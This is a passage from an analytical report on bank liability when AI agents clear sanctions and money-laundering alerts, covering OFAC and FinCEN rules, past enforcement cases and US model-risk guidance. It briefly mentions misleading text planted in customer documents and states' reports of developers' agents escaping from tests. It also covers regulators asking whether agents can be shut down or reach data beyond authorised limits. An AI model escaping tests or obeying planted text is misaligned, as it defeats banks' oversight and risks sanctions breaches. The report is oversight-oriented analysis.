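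If an agent misses 5 prohibited payments a year and nobody notices, the number open to penalty grows until it reaches 50, compared with 25 under the old rule. OFAC also considers how long the violations lasted and whether there were warning signs, so a fault that would have been an ordinary case in its first year may be an egregious one by its tenth. In the example, the base penalty for the same fault could rise about 50-fold, from $375,000 for a bank that finds and reports it in the first year to $18,885,000 for one that leaves it for OFAC to find after ten years.

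OFAC can also estimate the total value of the violations by extrapolation when there are many of them and calculating it would take too many resources. A bank that can search its archive for the faulty clearances has a better chance of replacing that estimate with an actual figure.

A payment that an agent clears in December 2026 will remain open to penalty until December 2036, a longer period than any agent of the kind banks now buy has been running. By then, the vendor may have replaced the model many times. Since March 2025, OFAC has also required firms to keep sanctions records for ten years. A self-disclosure must include enough detail for OFAC to understand fully what happened, but a record of the payment may not explain why the agent cleared it. Firms will probably also need to keep the evidence the agent processed, its instructions and the exact version of the model.

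### What OFAC expects of screening software

In 2019 OFAC published *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments*, its main guidance on how to build a sanctions compliance programme. The framework recommends management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. OFAC's regulations don't require most firms to have a formal programme, but the lack of one has often counted against firms in penalty cases. Stablecoin issuers may soon face firmer duties under sanctions-compliance requirements that FinCEN (the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network) and OFAC jointly proposed in April 2026 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026).

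In the Framework, OFAC makes no exception for purchased technology. A firm that relies on software should choose and calibrate it to suit its own risks and "routinely" test that it works. The testers should be independent of the work they test and have enough skill and authority. If they find a weakness, the firm should immediately put other controls in place until it has found and fixed the cause. For the example bank, that could mean sending all Arabic names back to analysts while it investigates the agent's trouble with Turkish spellings.

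Faulty screening software is one of ten causes of past violations that OFAC describes in an appendix. Some firms had not updated the sanctions lists in their software. Others had software that lacked the codes identifying sanctioned banks in payment messages, or that didn't allow for alternative spellings such as "Habana" for Havana and "Soudan" for Sudan.

The Framework predates today's AI agents and doesn't specifically address some of the ways they fail, such as a change of model version or misleading text planted in a customer's documents. Its general duty to test is broad enough to include both, but it doesn't specify how many cases a firm should test, how often, or what share of true matches a control may miss. A firm can therefore follow the Framework in good faith and still have little idea how often its agent is wrong.

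Following it can still save the firm money, though it would not undo the violation. OFAC may reduce a penalty if the firm had an effective programme at the time of the violation, and may consider the programme when deciding whether the case is egregious. In the example, avoiding a finding that the case is egregious would cut the base penalty for undisclosed payments by almost half.

### When the programme is what counts

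An AI agent that clears sanctions alerts may also clear money-laundering alerts, where the legal test is different. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, as amended, requires banks to have an anti-money-laundering programme. According to FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), Congress specified four parts in 1992: internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. FinCEN later added checks on customers.

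A bank must report a transaction if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that something is wrong, so missing one can itself be a violation. But the large civil penalties are for wilful violations, which include reckless ones. One such penalty, $125 million against UBS Financial Services in August 2026, was FinCEN's largest against a broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). If an agent wrongly closes a few money-laundering alerts, the bank can defend itself by showing that it designed, tested and staffed the programme sensibly, but this is no defence to liability for the payments to Haddad.

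The weakness of this approach is that "adequate" is vague. FinCEN (2026) concedes that its existing programme rules contain no standard for effectiveness. In practice, examiners have often judged banks on process and paperwork, and an AI agent can write a tidy file for every alert even when its decisions are wrong.

### The 2026 reform

On 7 April 2026 FinCEN proposed to rewrite the programme rules. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the new version would separate "establishing" a programme, which means designing it and keeping it current, from "maintaining" it, which means carrying it out. A bank that had properly established its programme generally wouldn't face enforcement action from FinCEN, or significant supervisory measures, unless it had a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain the programme. Federal banking supervisors would have to give FinCEN's director 30 days'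 notice before starting such a measure, except in urgent cases.

FinCEN also wants to reward banks for using AI, though it wouldn't require any particular technology. When deciding whether to act against a bank, the director would consider whether it uses innovative tools, such as AI, that show its programme is effective. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026) quotes a condition that the work should have "demonstrable outputs", so just buying an agent shouldn't earn much credit. A bank wouldn't face extra enforcement risk just for using such tools responsibly, but Mondaq's *Modernizing AML/CFT* warns that this isn't a safe harbour.

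It is hard to tell how the proposal would treat a faulty agent. If the bank gave the agent a bad rule for closing alerts, that looks like a design fault, and a bank with a badly designed programme wouldn't get the promised leniency. If the agent worked well until the vendor changed the model, that looks more like a maintenance fault, and FinCEN would have to decide whether it was significant or systemic. An agent that makes the same mistake in every similar file has a systemic fault in the ordinary sense, even if it has wrongly closed only a few alerts. But a bank could argue that so few errors are an isolated deficiency, which supervisors are supposed to tolerate under the proposal.

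Independent testers would have to use objective criteria and not replace the bank's judgement with their own. Under that rule, an auditor's measurement of how many suspicious cases the agent misses would be a much stronger finding than an opinion that the agent has too much freedom.

None of this is in force. Three other banking regulators issued matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. The comment period on FinCEN's proposal closed on 9 June, and Morrison Foerster still described the regulators' programme rules as proposals on 26 October. The enforcement policy is part of the same package, so banks can't rely on it yet. On 17 November FinCEN also proposed related rules on identifying the owners of corporate customers, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). The programme rule would take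 effect 12 months after FinCEN issues a final version, so even a final rule in December 2026 wouldn't apply until December 2027.

The programme reform also does not change strict liability for sanctions violations. A bank might therefore earn credit from FinCEN for using an AI agent to investigate money laundering and still owe OFAC a penalty for a payment the same agent cleared.

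## What have regulators done when automated controls failed?

When an automated control has failed, regulators have penalised the firm that relied on it, whether the cause was a coding error, an incomplete list or an employee who forgot to switch something back on. The eight cases below date from 2018 to 2026. Seven involve ordinary software, one involves a firm that did no screening at all, and none involves an AI agent. In the American sanctions cases, the penalty depended mostly on how much money moved and whether the firm reported the problem first. Neglecting to test also counted against firms, though less than OFAC's warnings about it might suggest.

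### TradeStation

TradeStation, an online broker in Florida, could not legally serve customers in Iran, Syria or Crimea, so it blocked connections from IP addresses in those places (an IP address identifies an internet connection and shows roughly where it comes from). OFAC (2026) describes two separate blocks, both of which had to fail before a customer in Tehran could trade. A firewall rejected connections from sanctioned places, and a tool from an outside supplier checked the address again when a customer logged in.

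The login check failed in April 2018, when TradeStation introduced new software to improve its mobile app. The software ran from a server in the United States, and the tool began checking the server's address instead of the customer's, so every mobile customer appeared to be in the United States. The check still worked on the website, which may be why nobody noticed.

For the next three years the app depended on the firewall alone. On 21 June 2021 an employee switched the firewall off to install an update from TradeStation's cloud provider and forgot to switch it back on. It stayed off until at least 15 June 2022. In that time, customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea made 481 trades worth $4,442,645 through the app.

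TradeStation had two ways of discovering this failure, and by the end of November 2021 it had lost both. One was a testing tool, built in 2018, that simulated connections from sanctioned places but never covered the app. TradeStation also found that its internet and cloud providers were blocking the simulated connections before they reached its own systems. The tests therefore could not show whether the firewall worked, and a connection blocked by a provider may well have looked like a pass. TradeStation stopped using the tool in November 2021 and did not replace it.

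The other was a daily alert that an outside service sent to compliance staff, listing customers the blocks had turned away. On 21 September 2021 the service emailed an employee that the subscription was about to expire. The employee neither renewed it nor told the compliance department, and for more than eight months nobody in compliance acted on the missing alerts. The alerts would not have listed the 481 trades, since they covered only connections the blocks had stopped. But when the alerts stopped arriving, someone should have asked whether the blocks were working.

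TradeStation found the failures in June 2022, reviewed its records and reported the trades to OFAC. Because TradeStation had disclosed the trades and OFAC did not consider the case egregious, the base penalty was $2,221,322, half the value of the trades. OFAC then halved the penalty to $1,110,661.

OFAC counted three things against TradeStation: its lack of even minimal care, the harm to the sanctions programmes, and its size and sophistication. On the first, OFAC noted that it had sent the firm a cautionary letter earlier in 2021 about other faults in its location blocking. In the firm's favour, OFAC counted its prompt repairs, its disclosure and cooperation, and the small share of its business involved. TradeStation had earned less than $2,000 from the trades, and the penalty was more than 500 times its revenue from them. OFAC did not give a percentage for each factor, so it is impossible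 to calculate how much the neglected testing added to the penalty.

OFAC used the case to warn other firms against a "set it and forget it" approach to compliance. It suggested checking that controls work after any outage, including planned maintenance. Lew and Hutchison (2026), in *OFAC Settlement Highlights Importance of Testing and Auditing Sanctions Compliance Controls*, recommend retesting even after IT work that shouldn't affect compliance, such as TradeStation's new app software. They also suggest keeping a checklist of expected alerts so that somebody notices when one doesn't arrive.

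### Interactive Brokers and IMG Academy

Interactive Brokers, an online broker with millions of customers, had similar problems with its own location blocks for much longer. OFAC (2025) counted 12,367 apparent violations between July 2016 and January 2024. OFAC calls violations "apparent" when it settles a case without a formal finding. Nearly 12,000 of these were transactions by some 200 customers in Iran, Cuba, Syria and Crimea. Some of these customers got through because of a bug, and others because the firm did not add Crimea to its blocking list until May 2019, or Sevastopol, a major Crimean city, until June 2021. The firm did not adequately audit or test the blocks during those years.

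The remaining few hundred violations had varied causes. The firm sent 259 transfers to sanctioned Russian banks because it wrongly believed that temporary licences allowed them. It also made 29 prohibited sales of securities through a system that had no sanctions check and automatically sold the holdings of customers with too little collateral for their loans.

Two of the smallest incidents most closely resemble the work AI agents now do. In September 2018 the firm's screening software correctly flagged a customer whom OFAC had listed over corruption in Venezuela, but staff cleared the alert as a false match, and the firm processed 13 transactions worth about $136,000 for the customer between then and June 2019. In June 2019 the software flagged another customer, listed for links to the Assad government in Syria. The firm had too few resources to review its alerts promptly and no clear procedure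 for deciding which were urgent, so two transfers worth about $339,000 went out before staff reviewed the alert. An AI agent could probably have prevented the Syrian transfers by reading the alert within minutes, but it could also have wrongly cleared the Venezuelan alert, as the staff did.

Interactive Brokers found the violations through a compliance review it started itself in 2018. The statutory maximum penalty was more than $5.2 billion, but because the firm disclosed the violations and the case was not egregious, the base penalty was $60,130,059. The firm paid $11,832,136, about 80% less than the base penalty. OFAC gave it credit for spending more than $10 million on repairs, for years of reviews, often begun without being asked, and for having no recent penalties.

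IMG Academy, a boarding school and sports training centre in Florida, had no sanctions screening at all. Between 2018 and 2022 it signed yearly enrolment agreements with two parents whom OFAC had listed for supporting a Mexican drug cartel, and both gave full names that matched the list. OFAC (2026) found that the school had shown "reckless disregard" by never checking. The school reported the 89 apparent violations as soon as it learned of them, but it got no credit for disclosure because OFAC had already opened an investigation. It paid the full base penalty of $1,720,000. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026), the factors for and against the school cancelled out.

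The school paid about $19,000 per violation, compared with $2,300 for TradeStation and $960 for Interactive Brokers. Transaction size and disclosure, rather than the school's lack of any control, probably explain most of the gap. A year's tuition was close to $100,000, while TradeStation's average trade was worth about $9,000, and the two brokers had their base penalties cut for disclosing.

### Earlier cases

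**Apple** failed to identify a sanctioned company because its screening tool didn't account for differences in punctuation and capitalization. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), OFAC listed SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian app developer, as a drug trafficker in February 2015. Apple screened its developers the same day, but the tool did not match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. ("D.o.o." is the Slovenian term for a limited company.) Apple also had the company's exact address and the full name of its owner, who was on the list too, but it didn't screen him because its records showed him as an account administrator, not a developer.

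Apple identified SIS two years later, after improving its tool, but for several more months it kept paying a second company for apps that SIS had transferred to that company. OFAC found reckless disregard, but Apple had disclosed the violations, and it paid $466,912 against a base penalty of $576,434. The year before, OFAC had penalised Cobham Holdings in a similar case. The Report on Supply Chain Compliance (2020) recalls that Cobham also screened a listed party, found no match and continued doing business with it.

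**Amazon** made sales to sanctioned people and to customers in Crimea, Iran and Syria between 2011 and 2018, which OFAC (2020) blamed on deficient screening. For example, when an order was addressed to "Yalta, Krimea", Amazon's software flagged neither the Crimean city nor the alternative spelling of Crimea (OFAC, quoted in WorldECR 2020). It also let through orders to Iranian embassies in other countries. FreightWaves' *Feds fine Amazon for selling to sanctioned countries* values the sales at about $269,000. Amazon disclosed them and paid half their value, $134,523. JD Supra puts the maximum statutory penalty at more than $1 billion.

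The other three cases concern laws against money laundering or general duties to maintain good controls. In 2012, the **Commonwealth Bank of Australia** introduced machines that accepted anonymous cash deposits of up to A$20,000. According to the bank's account in Fox Business' *Commonwealth Bank Blames Coding Error for Alleged Breaches of Money-Laundering Law*, a coding error occurred later that year after an unrelated software update, and the machines stopped creating the reports that Australian law requires on large cash transactions. The error became apparent only in 2015.

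Commonwealth Bank (2018) admitted filing 53,506 reports late, and the Federal Court of Australia ordered it to pay A$700 million. AUSTRAC, the regulator that brought the case, called this the largest civil penalty in the country's corporate history. The penalty covered more than the coding error that delayed the reports. The bank also admitted failures in assessing the risks of its deposit machines and in monitoring transactions, as International Business Times' *CBA agrees to pay $700M penalty as AUSTRAC settlement* reports.

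From 2017, **Starling Bank**, a British app-based bank, screened individual customers against only 39 of the 3,088 listed people it should have checked, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Someone had misconfigured the screening software so that it covered only listed people who were British citizens or residents. From July 2022 to January 2023, it raised no sanctions alerts on individual customers. Starling kept no statistics on alert volumes and had no formal method for testing the software, so seven months passed before its compliance function found the problem in a review.

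Starling could have found it much earlier. In March 2021 the FCA had written to the bank with several concerns, including that it checked customers only against listed people with links to Britain. After the discovery, Starling rescreened 3.5 million customers and nearly 4 million past payments. This produced more than 800,000 alerts, and the payments review alone took until September 2024. Starling found several possible breaches, and at least one listed person had opened an account. The bank paid £28,959,426 for this and a separate failure, opening more than 54,000 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

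**Metro Bank**, also British, failed to monitor 46.5 million transactions worth £31.5 billion over three years. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces this to a mismatch of dates. If a customer opened an account and used it the same day, the account was missing from the data sent to the monitoring software. The software then rejected every transaction on that account until somebody updated the account's record. Same-day transactions can be suspicious, since criminals often want to use a new account quickly.

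Junior staff noticed a problem and warned in a 2018 report that if a record failed to reach the software, "it may fail silently". A senior committee agreed in January 2018 to look into the rejected data, then removed the decision from its minutes because nobody had yet substantiated the concern. Metro Bank found the cause by accident in April 2019, while testing an upgrade to another system. A coding error in its later review of the missing transactions left out more than 4,000 alerts. The review eventually led to 153 reports of suspicious activity. The bank paid a fine of £16,675,200.

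Hickman & Rose's *Metro Bank* notes that the FCA had also criticised the automated monitoring at NatWest, HSBC and Santander, and that poor data going into such systems was a recurring problem.

### The cases compared

| Firm | What failed | How long | How it came to light | Penalty | What raised or lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TradeStation, 2026 | App software defeated one location block, and an employee left the other off | Nearly 1 year with both down | The firm found it | $1,110,661 | Raised: no effective testing, earlier warning. Lowered: disclosure, quick repairs |
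| IMG Academy, 2026 | The school did no screening | About 5 years | OFAC was already investigating | $1,720,000 | Raised: reckless disregard. Lowered: cooperation, new compliance programme |
| Interactive Brokers, 2025 | Bug, gaps in blocking list, staff errors | 7½ years | The firm's own review | $11,832,136 | Raised: long neglect. Lowered: disclosure, costly repairs, extensive reviews |
| Metro Bank, 2024 | Data feed left out accounts | 3 years | Test of another system | £16,675,200 | Raised: ample published guidance, earlier unrelated fine. Lowered: cooperation, repairs, settlement |
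| Starling Bank, 2024 | Software used 39 of 3,088 names | 5½ years | Compliance review | £28,959,426 | Raised: FCA reminder in 2022. Lowered: cooperation, repairs, settlement |
| Amazon, 2020 | Software missed names and places | 7 years | Amazon disclosed it | $134,523 | Lowered: disclosure |
| Apple, 2019 | Tool missed a company's name | 2 years | Apple improved its tool | $466,912 | Raised: several failures at once, slow correction. Lowered: disclosure, clean record |
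| Commonwealth Bank, 2018 | Coding error stopped reports | About 3 years | Became apparent to the bank in 2015 | A$700 million | Raised: wider failures in risk assessment and monitoring |

### Do regulators punish the fault or the neglect?

In each of these cases the regulator treated the failure as the firm's own. Apple attributed its mistake to its screening tool, and OFAC penalised it anyway. TradeStation's login tool came from an outside supplier, but it apparently worked as designed until TradeStation changed its own app. Starling's problem was a bad configuration, and Metro's was a bad data feed. None of the eight firms had tested a purchased product thoroughly and then suffered from a hidden defect in it. Such a firm would still be liable to OFAC under strict liability, but these cases don't show how lenient OFAC would be about the penalty.

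Careful firms may also seldom appear in published cases. OFAC can close a matter with a private warning letter, as it did with TradeStation's earlier fault. Outsiders know about that letter only because OFAC mentioned it in the later settlement. If firms with good testing usually get such letters, the published penalties will mostly involve firms that neglected testing. Neglect would then matter more than the penalty amounts suggest, because it would help determine whether a firm is penalized at all.

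Among the American firms that paid penalties, neglect of testing doesn't explain who paid most relative to the value of the prohibited transactions. Amazon paid 50% of that value, Apple 41%, TradeStation 25% and Interactive Brokers 10%. All four had disclosed their violations, so each penalty calculation started from half the value. OFAC faulted Interactive Brokers for at least eight years of inadequate care, yet it paid the smallest share, probably because it spent money on repairs and cooperated for a long time.

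OFAC also treated none of its five cases as egregious, even though it found reckless disregard at Apple and IMG Academy. An egregious finding would have raised the base penalty far more than any adjustment OFAC made. For Apple, it would have set the base at half the statutory maximum, about $37 million, instead of $576,434.

The inference is much stronger for Britain. The FCA fined Starling and Metro for breaching a rule that requires "reasonable care" in organising a firm's affairs, so a software fault without any neglect would not have been a breach. The FCA considered Metro's lack of a routine check on whether its data was complete a serious failure, and thought such a check could have exposed the fault sooner. Even so, the FCA used considerable discretion in setting the fines. Its method produced starting figures of about £318 million for Metro and £168 million for Starling. It judged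 these disproportionate and cut them to about £24 million and £40 million, before a 30% discount for settling.

### Waiting for a first AI agent case

The failures in the table occurred in location blocks, name-matching tools, lists, data feeds and human review, and none occurred in a generative or agentic AI system. A case about an AI agent might be hard to recognise, because the notices usually describe what a control did and not the technology behind it. OFAC's account of the Apple case, for example, refers only to a "sanctions screening tool".

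If regulators have not yet penalised anyone over an AI agent, that is only weak evidence that the agents work well. Where the date of discovery is clear, the penalty came between 20 months (Starling) and five and a half years (Metro) after the fault was found. Nasdaq Verafin launched its agents at the end of 2025. If a bank had found a serious fault on the first day, similar delays would put the penalty between about August 2027 and the middle of 2031. The penalty for a fault that nobody has found yet would come later still.

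### How far the precedents apply to AI agents

An agent that clears alerts would have prevented very few of these failures, because at TradeStation, Starling and Metro, and in most of the Interactive Brokers violations, there would have been no alert for it to read. For a bank that buys an agent, the cases therefore apply directly to everything around it: the lists, the data, the switches and the people who are supposed to notice when something stops working.

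AI would probably have matched names better. A language model that can recognise Abdurrahman as a spelling of Abd al-Rahman is unlikely to miss "SIS DOO" or "Krimea". Apple and Amazon might have avoided part of their penalties by using one, if they had given it all the relevant names and addresses.

The only close precedent for the decision to clear an alert is the case of the Venezuelan customer at Interactive Brokers. OFAC counted the employee's error among the firm's violations and did not suggest that the employee's judgement excused the firm. There is no obvious reason for OFAC to treat an AI agent's judgement differently.

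The warning signs would be different, however. At TradeStation and Starling, expected alerts stopped arriving, which was a conspicuous sign. When an agent wrongly clears 5 alerts out of a million, alerts keep arriving and files keep accumulating, so a checklist of expected alerts would show nothing unusual. Metro's junior staff noticed the rejected data because they were working with it, and a bank that replaces such staff with an agent loses people who might have raised the alarm.

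Software that follows fixed rules also makes it easier to work out which cases a fault affected. Once Metro understood its fault, it could identify the affected accounts and run the same monitoring rules over the missing transactions. An AI agent may give a different answer when it reads the same file again, and its written reasons may not show why it went wrong. A bank could search for similar cases, but to be confident of finding them all, it might have to review every alert the agent had cleared. Starling's 800,000 alerts give some idea of the work involved.

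It is also unclear when to retest an AI control. The failures at TradeStation and the Commonwealth Bank began around software updates, and a careful firm could have tested its controls after each update. But the developer of an AI model may change it without the bank installing anything.

With an AI agent, the biggest difference may be in what regulators can call neglect. One simulated connection from Iran, if it reached TradeStation's systems, would have shown whether the firewall was on. One test would not reliably expose an agent that misses 5% of true matches, because the agent would pass it 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it would have a 36% chance of passing 20 tests in a row. OFAC and the FCA faulted firms that had hardly tested at all, so they did not have to decide how many tests would have been enough.

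## Do the rules on managing model risk cover AI agents?

In the United States, the rules mostly do not cover AI agents. Model risk management is how a bank tests, approves, monitors and documents the models it relies on. Since April 2026, the main American guidance on it has expressly excluded generative and agentic AI, so it covers a statistical program that raises sanctions alerts but not an agent that clears them. The bank must still obey the laws that the agent is supposed to help it follow, and in November one federal regulator gave its examiners a separate guide to AI. Britain's regulator defines a model broadly enough to include an agent, and Singapore's has proposed guidelines that explicitly cover agents.

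### The guidance of 2011 and 2021

Banks use models to price loans, estimate losses and decide how much capital to hold, and a bad estimate can cost a bank a lot of money before anyone notices. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on this risk. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017.

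In SR 11-7, the agencies asked banks to list their models, document how they worked and validate them, which means checking that each model does its job. Validation consisted of examining the reasoning behind the model, monitoring it in use and comparing its results with what happened. The agencies also asked for "effective challenge", critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to force changes. According to State of AI (2026), an online reference on AI governance, the agencies wrote SR 11-7 for fairly simple statistical tools, but by April 2026 it was the main framework they were applying to AI, including generative AI.

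In April 2021 the agencies issued a companion statement, SR 21-8, on the systems banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering law. It added no requirements. A bank could decide whether a monitoring system was a model, and the agencies did not expect it to repeat tests it already ran under its anti-money-laundering programme.

The OCC went further in an August 2021 handbook booklet for its examiners. According to State of AI, the OCC wrote that a bank should manage an AI system with as much care as the risk of the work it supported required, even if the system did not count as a model. An agent that clears sanctions alerts supports a function with strict liability, so under that guidance a bank would have had to manage it carefully.

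On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 and SR 21-8 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC issued the same text with its own bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and withdrew the handbook booklet the same day.

### Three screening tools

The 2011 definition of a model was broad. As quoted in RiskTemplate's *AI Model Risk Management Checklist* (2026), it included any quantitative method that used "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories" to turn data into quantitative estimates. In SR 26-2, the agencies added the word "complex" and dropped "mathematical". They also expressly excluded simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. In footnote 3, they excluded generative and agentic AI as well, because it is "novel and rapidly evolving".

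The table applies this definition to three tools a bank might use on the payment to Abdurrahman Haddad, who appears on the sanctions list as Abd al-Rahman Haddad.

| Tool | What it does with the payment | Does SR 26-2 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule filter | Holds the payment if the name is identical to a listed one, or appears on a fixed table of alternative spellings | No. It follows fixed rules and estimates nothing |
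| Statistical matcher | Estimates from past decisions how likely it is that the payee is the listed man, and raises an alert above a threshold | Yes. It uses statistics to produce a quantitative estimate |
| AI agent | Reads the alert and the customer's file, decides whether the two men are the same and writes down its reasons | No. Footnote 3 excludes it |

Real products are harder to classify. Ordinary fuzzy matching is mathematics, but arguably not statistics, economics or finance, and it isn't very complex. A bank that treated its fuzzy matcher as a model under the 2011 definition may now be able to take it off the list. A language model that only scores pairs of names from 0 to 100, as in Allen and Hatfield's test, does much the same job as the statistical matcher and also returns a number, but footnote 3 excludes it because it is generative AI.

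Many banks will use a statistical matcher to raise alerts and an agent to clear them. In that case, SR 26-2 covers the matcher but not the agent. The agencies ask banks to consider how models depend on one another, but an agent that receives a model's output isn't a model under their definition.

SR 26-2 probably wouldn't have covered the controls that failed at Apple, Starling and TradeStation either. Apple's tool missed a company because of punctuation, Starling's software used only a fraction of the list, and TradeStation left a firewall off. As far as the enforcement notices describe these controls, none was clearly a "complex quantitative method". Model risk guidance deals with bad estimates, but many screening failures have simpler causes.

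### What the guidance asks for when it does apply

A bank that uses the statistical matcher would first consider how material the model is. That depends on the model's purpose and on its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies generally consider models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements riskier than others, so a sanctions matcher's purpose makes it more material. At a bank with a million alerts a year, its exposure is high too. Material models warrant more rigorous oversight. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to identify it and watch whether it becomes more important.

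The bank would then validate the matcher, usually before its first use. If the bank urgently needed to start earlier, it would limit the matcher's use or monitor it more closely until validation was complete. The agencies kept the three parts of validation from 2011, but how often and how deeply to validate depends on the model and how much it changes.

Comparing results with real outcomes is the hardest of the three parts for a screening tool. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but a bank that lets a payment to Haddad through may never learn who he was. The bank can compare the matcher's alerts with analysts' verdicts, but it has almost no outcomes for payments that raised no alert. SR 26-2 doesn't discuss this problem, which is just as serious for a covered matcher as for an excluded agent.

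Effective challenge is largely unchanged. Reviewers still need expertise, enough independence to stay objective and enough influence to change the model. But the agencies now give more weight to the rigour of a review than to where the reviewers sit in the organisation. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes this as a more flexible approach to independence. It may suit a small bank where only a few people understand the matcher, but it also makes it easier for a bank to let the project head choose a friendly reviewer.

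A bank that buys the matcher from a vendor still needs to validate it. The agencies accept that the vendor may keep its code and data secret, but the bank should understand the product's design, development data and performance, and keep checking that it works. The British survey found that many firms fall well short of this and rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances.

The agencies say these principles are most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need them if it has unusually many or complex models, or does things that community banks normally don't. Most American banks are below the threshold, including many likely buyers of off-the-shelf agents, so size is usually a second reason that a small bank buying an agent is outside the guidance.

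Even a large bank with a covered model doesn't have to follow the guidance. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They cite their own regulations, which have barred examiners since 2021 from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. The statement repeats this existing policy more prominently than usual.

### What still binds the bank

SR 26-2 leaves banks to choose the controls for tools outside its scope, with only the direction in footnote 3 that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the "appropriate governance and controls". This is weaker than the sentence in the OCC's old handbook, which started from the risk of the work that the AI does. The footnote gives little help to a bank with poor practices, though a bank with good ones will probably choose the same controls under either wording.

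Footnote 1 is more forceful, stating that supervisors may still act over violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. The latter is a broad standard in American banking law that lets supervisors stop a bank from taking unreasonable risks even if it has broken no specific rule. A bank would be unlikely to avoid such action by arguing that the footnote doesn't apply because its agent isn't a "model". Supervisors get these powers from statutes, and the guidance can neither create nor remove them.

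The bank's duties under sanctions law and the Bank Secrecy Act are also unchanged. For an agent that clears sanctions alerts, OFAC's 2019 framework is now a more direct source of advice than the guidance on model risk, even though bank supervisors have written much more about testing models.

The exclusion matters less than it might seem, since nobody could have enforced SR 26-2 against a bank. But banks and examiners have lost a shared standard. Under the old guidance, a validator who wanted to delay an agent's launch could point to a document that the bank's supervisor had written and its managers knew. Now the validator has to persuade those managers on the merits, against a business unit that can point to the labour the agent would save.

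### What the agencies did next

In the April bulletin, the OCC said the three agencies would issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. Regulators use such requests to gather evidence from banks and the public, usually before writing rules or guidance. The agencies apparently had not issued the request by early December.

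In May the OCC published its regular report on risks to banks. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) interpreted the report as a sign that guidance was coming. But the report concentrated on fraud and cyberattacks, which are different risks from a bank's own agent clearing the wrong alert.

By June, supervisors from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI in routine examinations without waiting for guidance, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). They asked whether a system could reach data beyond its authorised limits, whether the bank could shut it down, whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's own standards, and what plans the bank had for when AI fails. The questions were meant only to help the regulators understand how banks use AI, but a bank that can't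 tell its examiner how to shut down its agent has found a gap in its controls.

State supervisors oversee most American banks, including many small ones. Their examiners received their own guide in September, according to American Banker's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

Later that month, 26 state and territorial attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI immediately. Their letter, dated 23 September, went to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate, according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026). They warned that unchecked AI could soon threaten the financial system, among other things, and cited cases in which developers' agents had escaped from tests. They want federal oversight of safety testing, public findings after incidents, and continued power for the states to oversee the industry,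 according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). These demands concern the companies that develop AI, so even if Congress met all of them, footnote 3 would still exclude agents from the banks' guidance.

By October, banks were facing more pointed questions. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three top American regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, had AI agents in their cyber defences and could control increasingly autonomous systems.

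### The OCC's guide for examiners

On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), its first examiner guide to AI. An executive order earlier that autumn had introduced "super intelligence" as the government's term for what the law previously called artificial intelligence, so the guide covers ordinary AI products. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

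The principles of SR 26-2 apply only to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, according to a footnote in OCC (2026), so the new guide is more relevant to generative and agentic AI. The guide has sixteen components, from permitted use and human oversight to testing and internal audit. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. For example, if an agent could let a bank breach sanctions law, they would treat that as a compliance risk and expect the bank to do the same.

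The guide classifies AI by what could go wrong, while SR 26-2 classifies a tool by the method it uses. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The guide's test is better for sanctions, because OFAC's penalty for the payment to Haddad doesn't depend on whether a rule, a regression or a language model let it through.

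Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors a bank might consider, including the consequences of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much autonomy the system has. An agent that clears alerts by itself should rank near the top on these factors, because a wrong clearance can break the law and the bank may not be able to get the money back.

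The OCC also distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person approves an output before anyone acts on it, as when an agent only recommends. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Sampled review does not provide this for individual payments if it happens after they have left, because the reviewer can then only suspend the agent and prevent the next error. To provide it, the bank would have to hold the riskier payments for a while after clearance.

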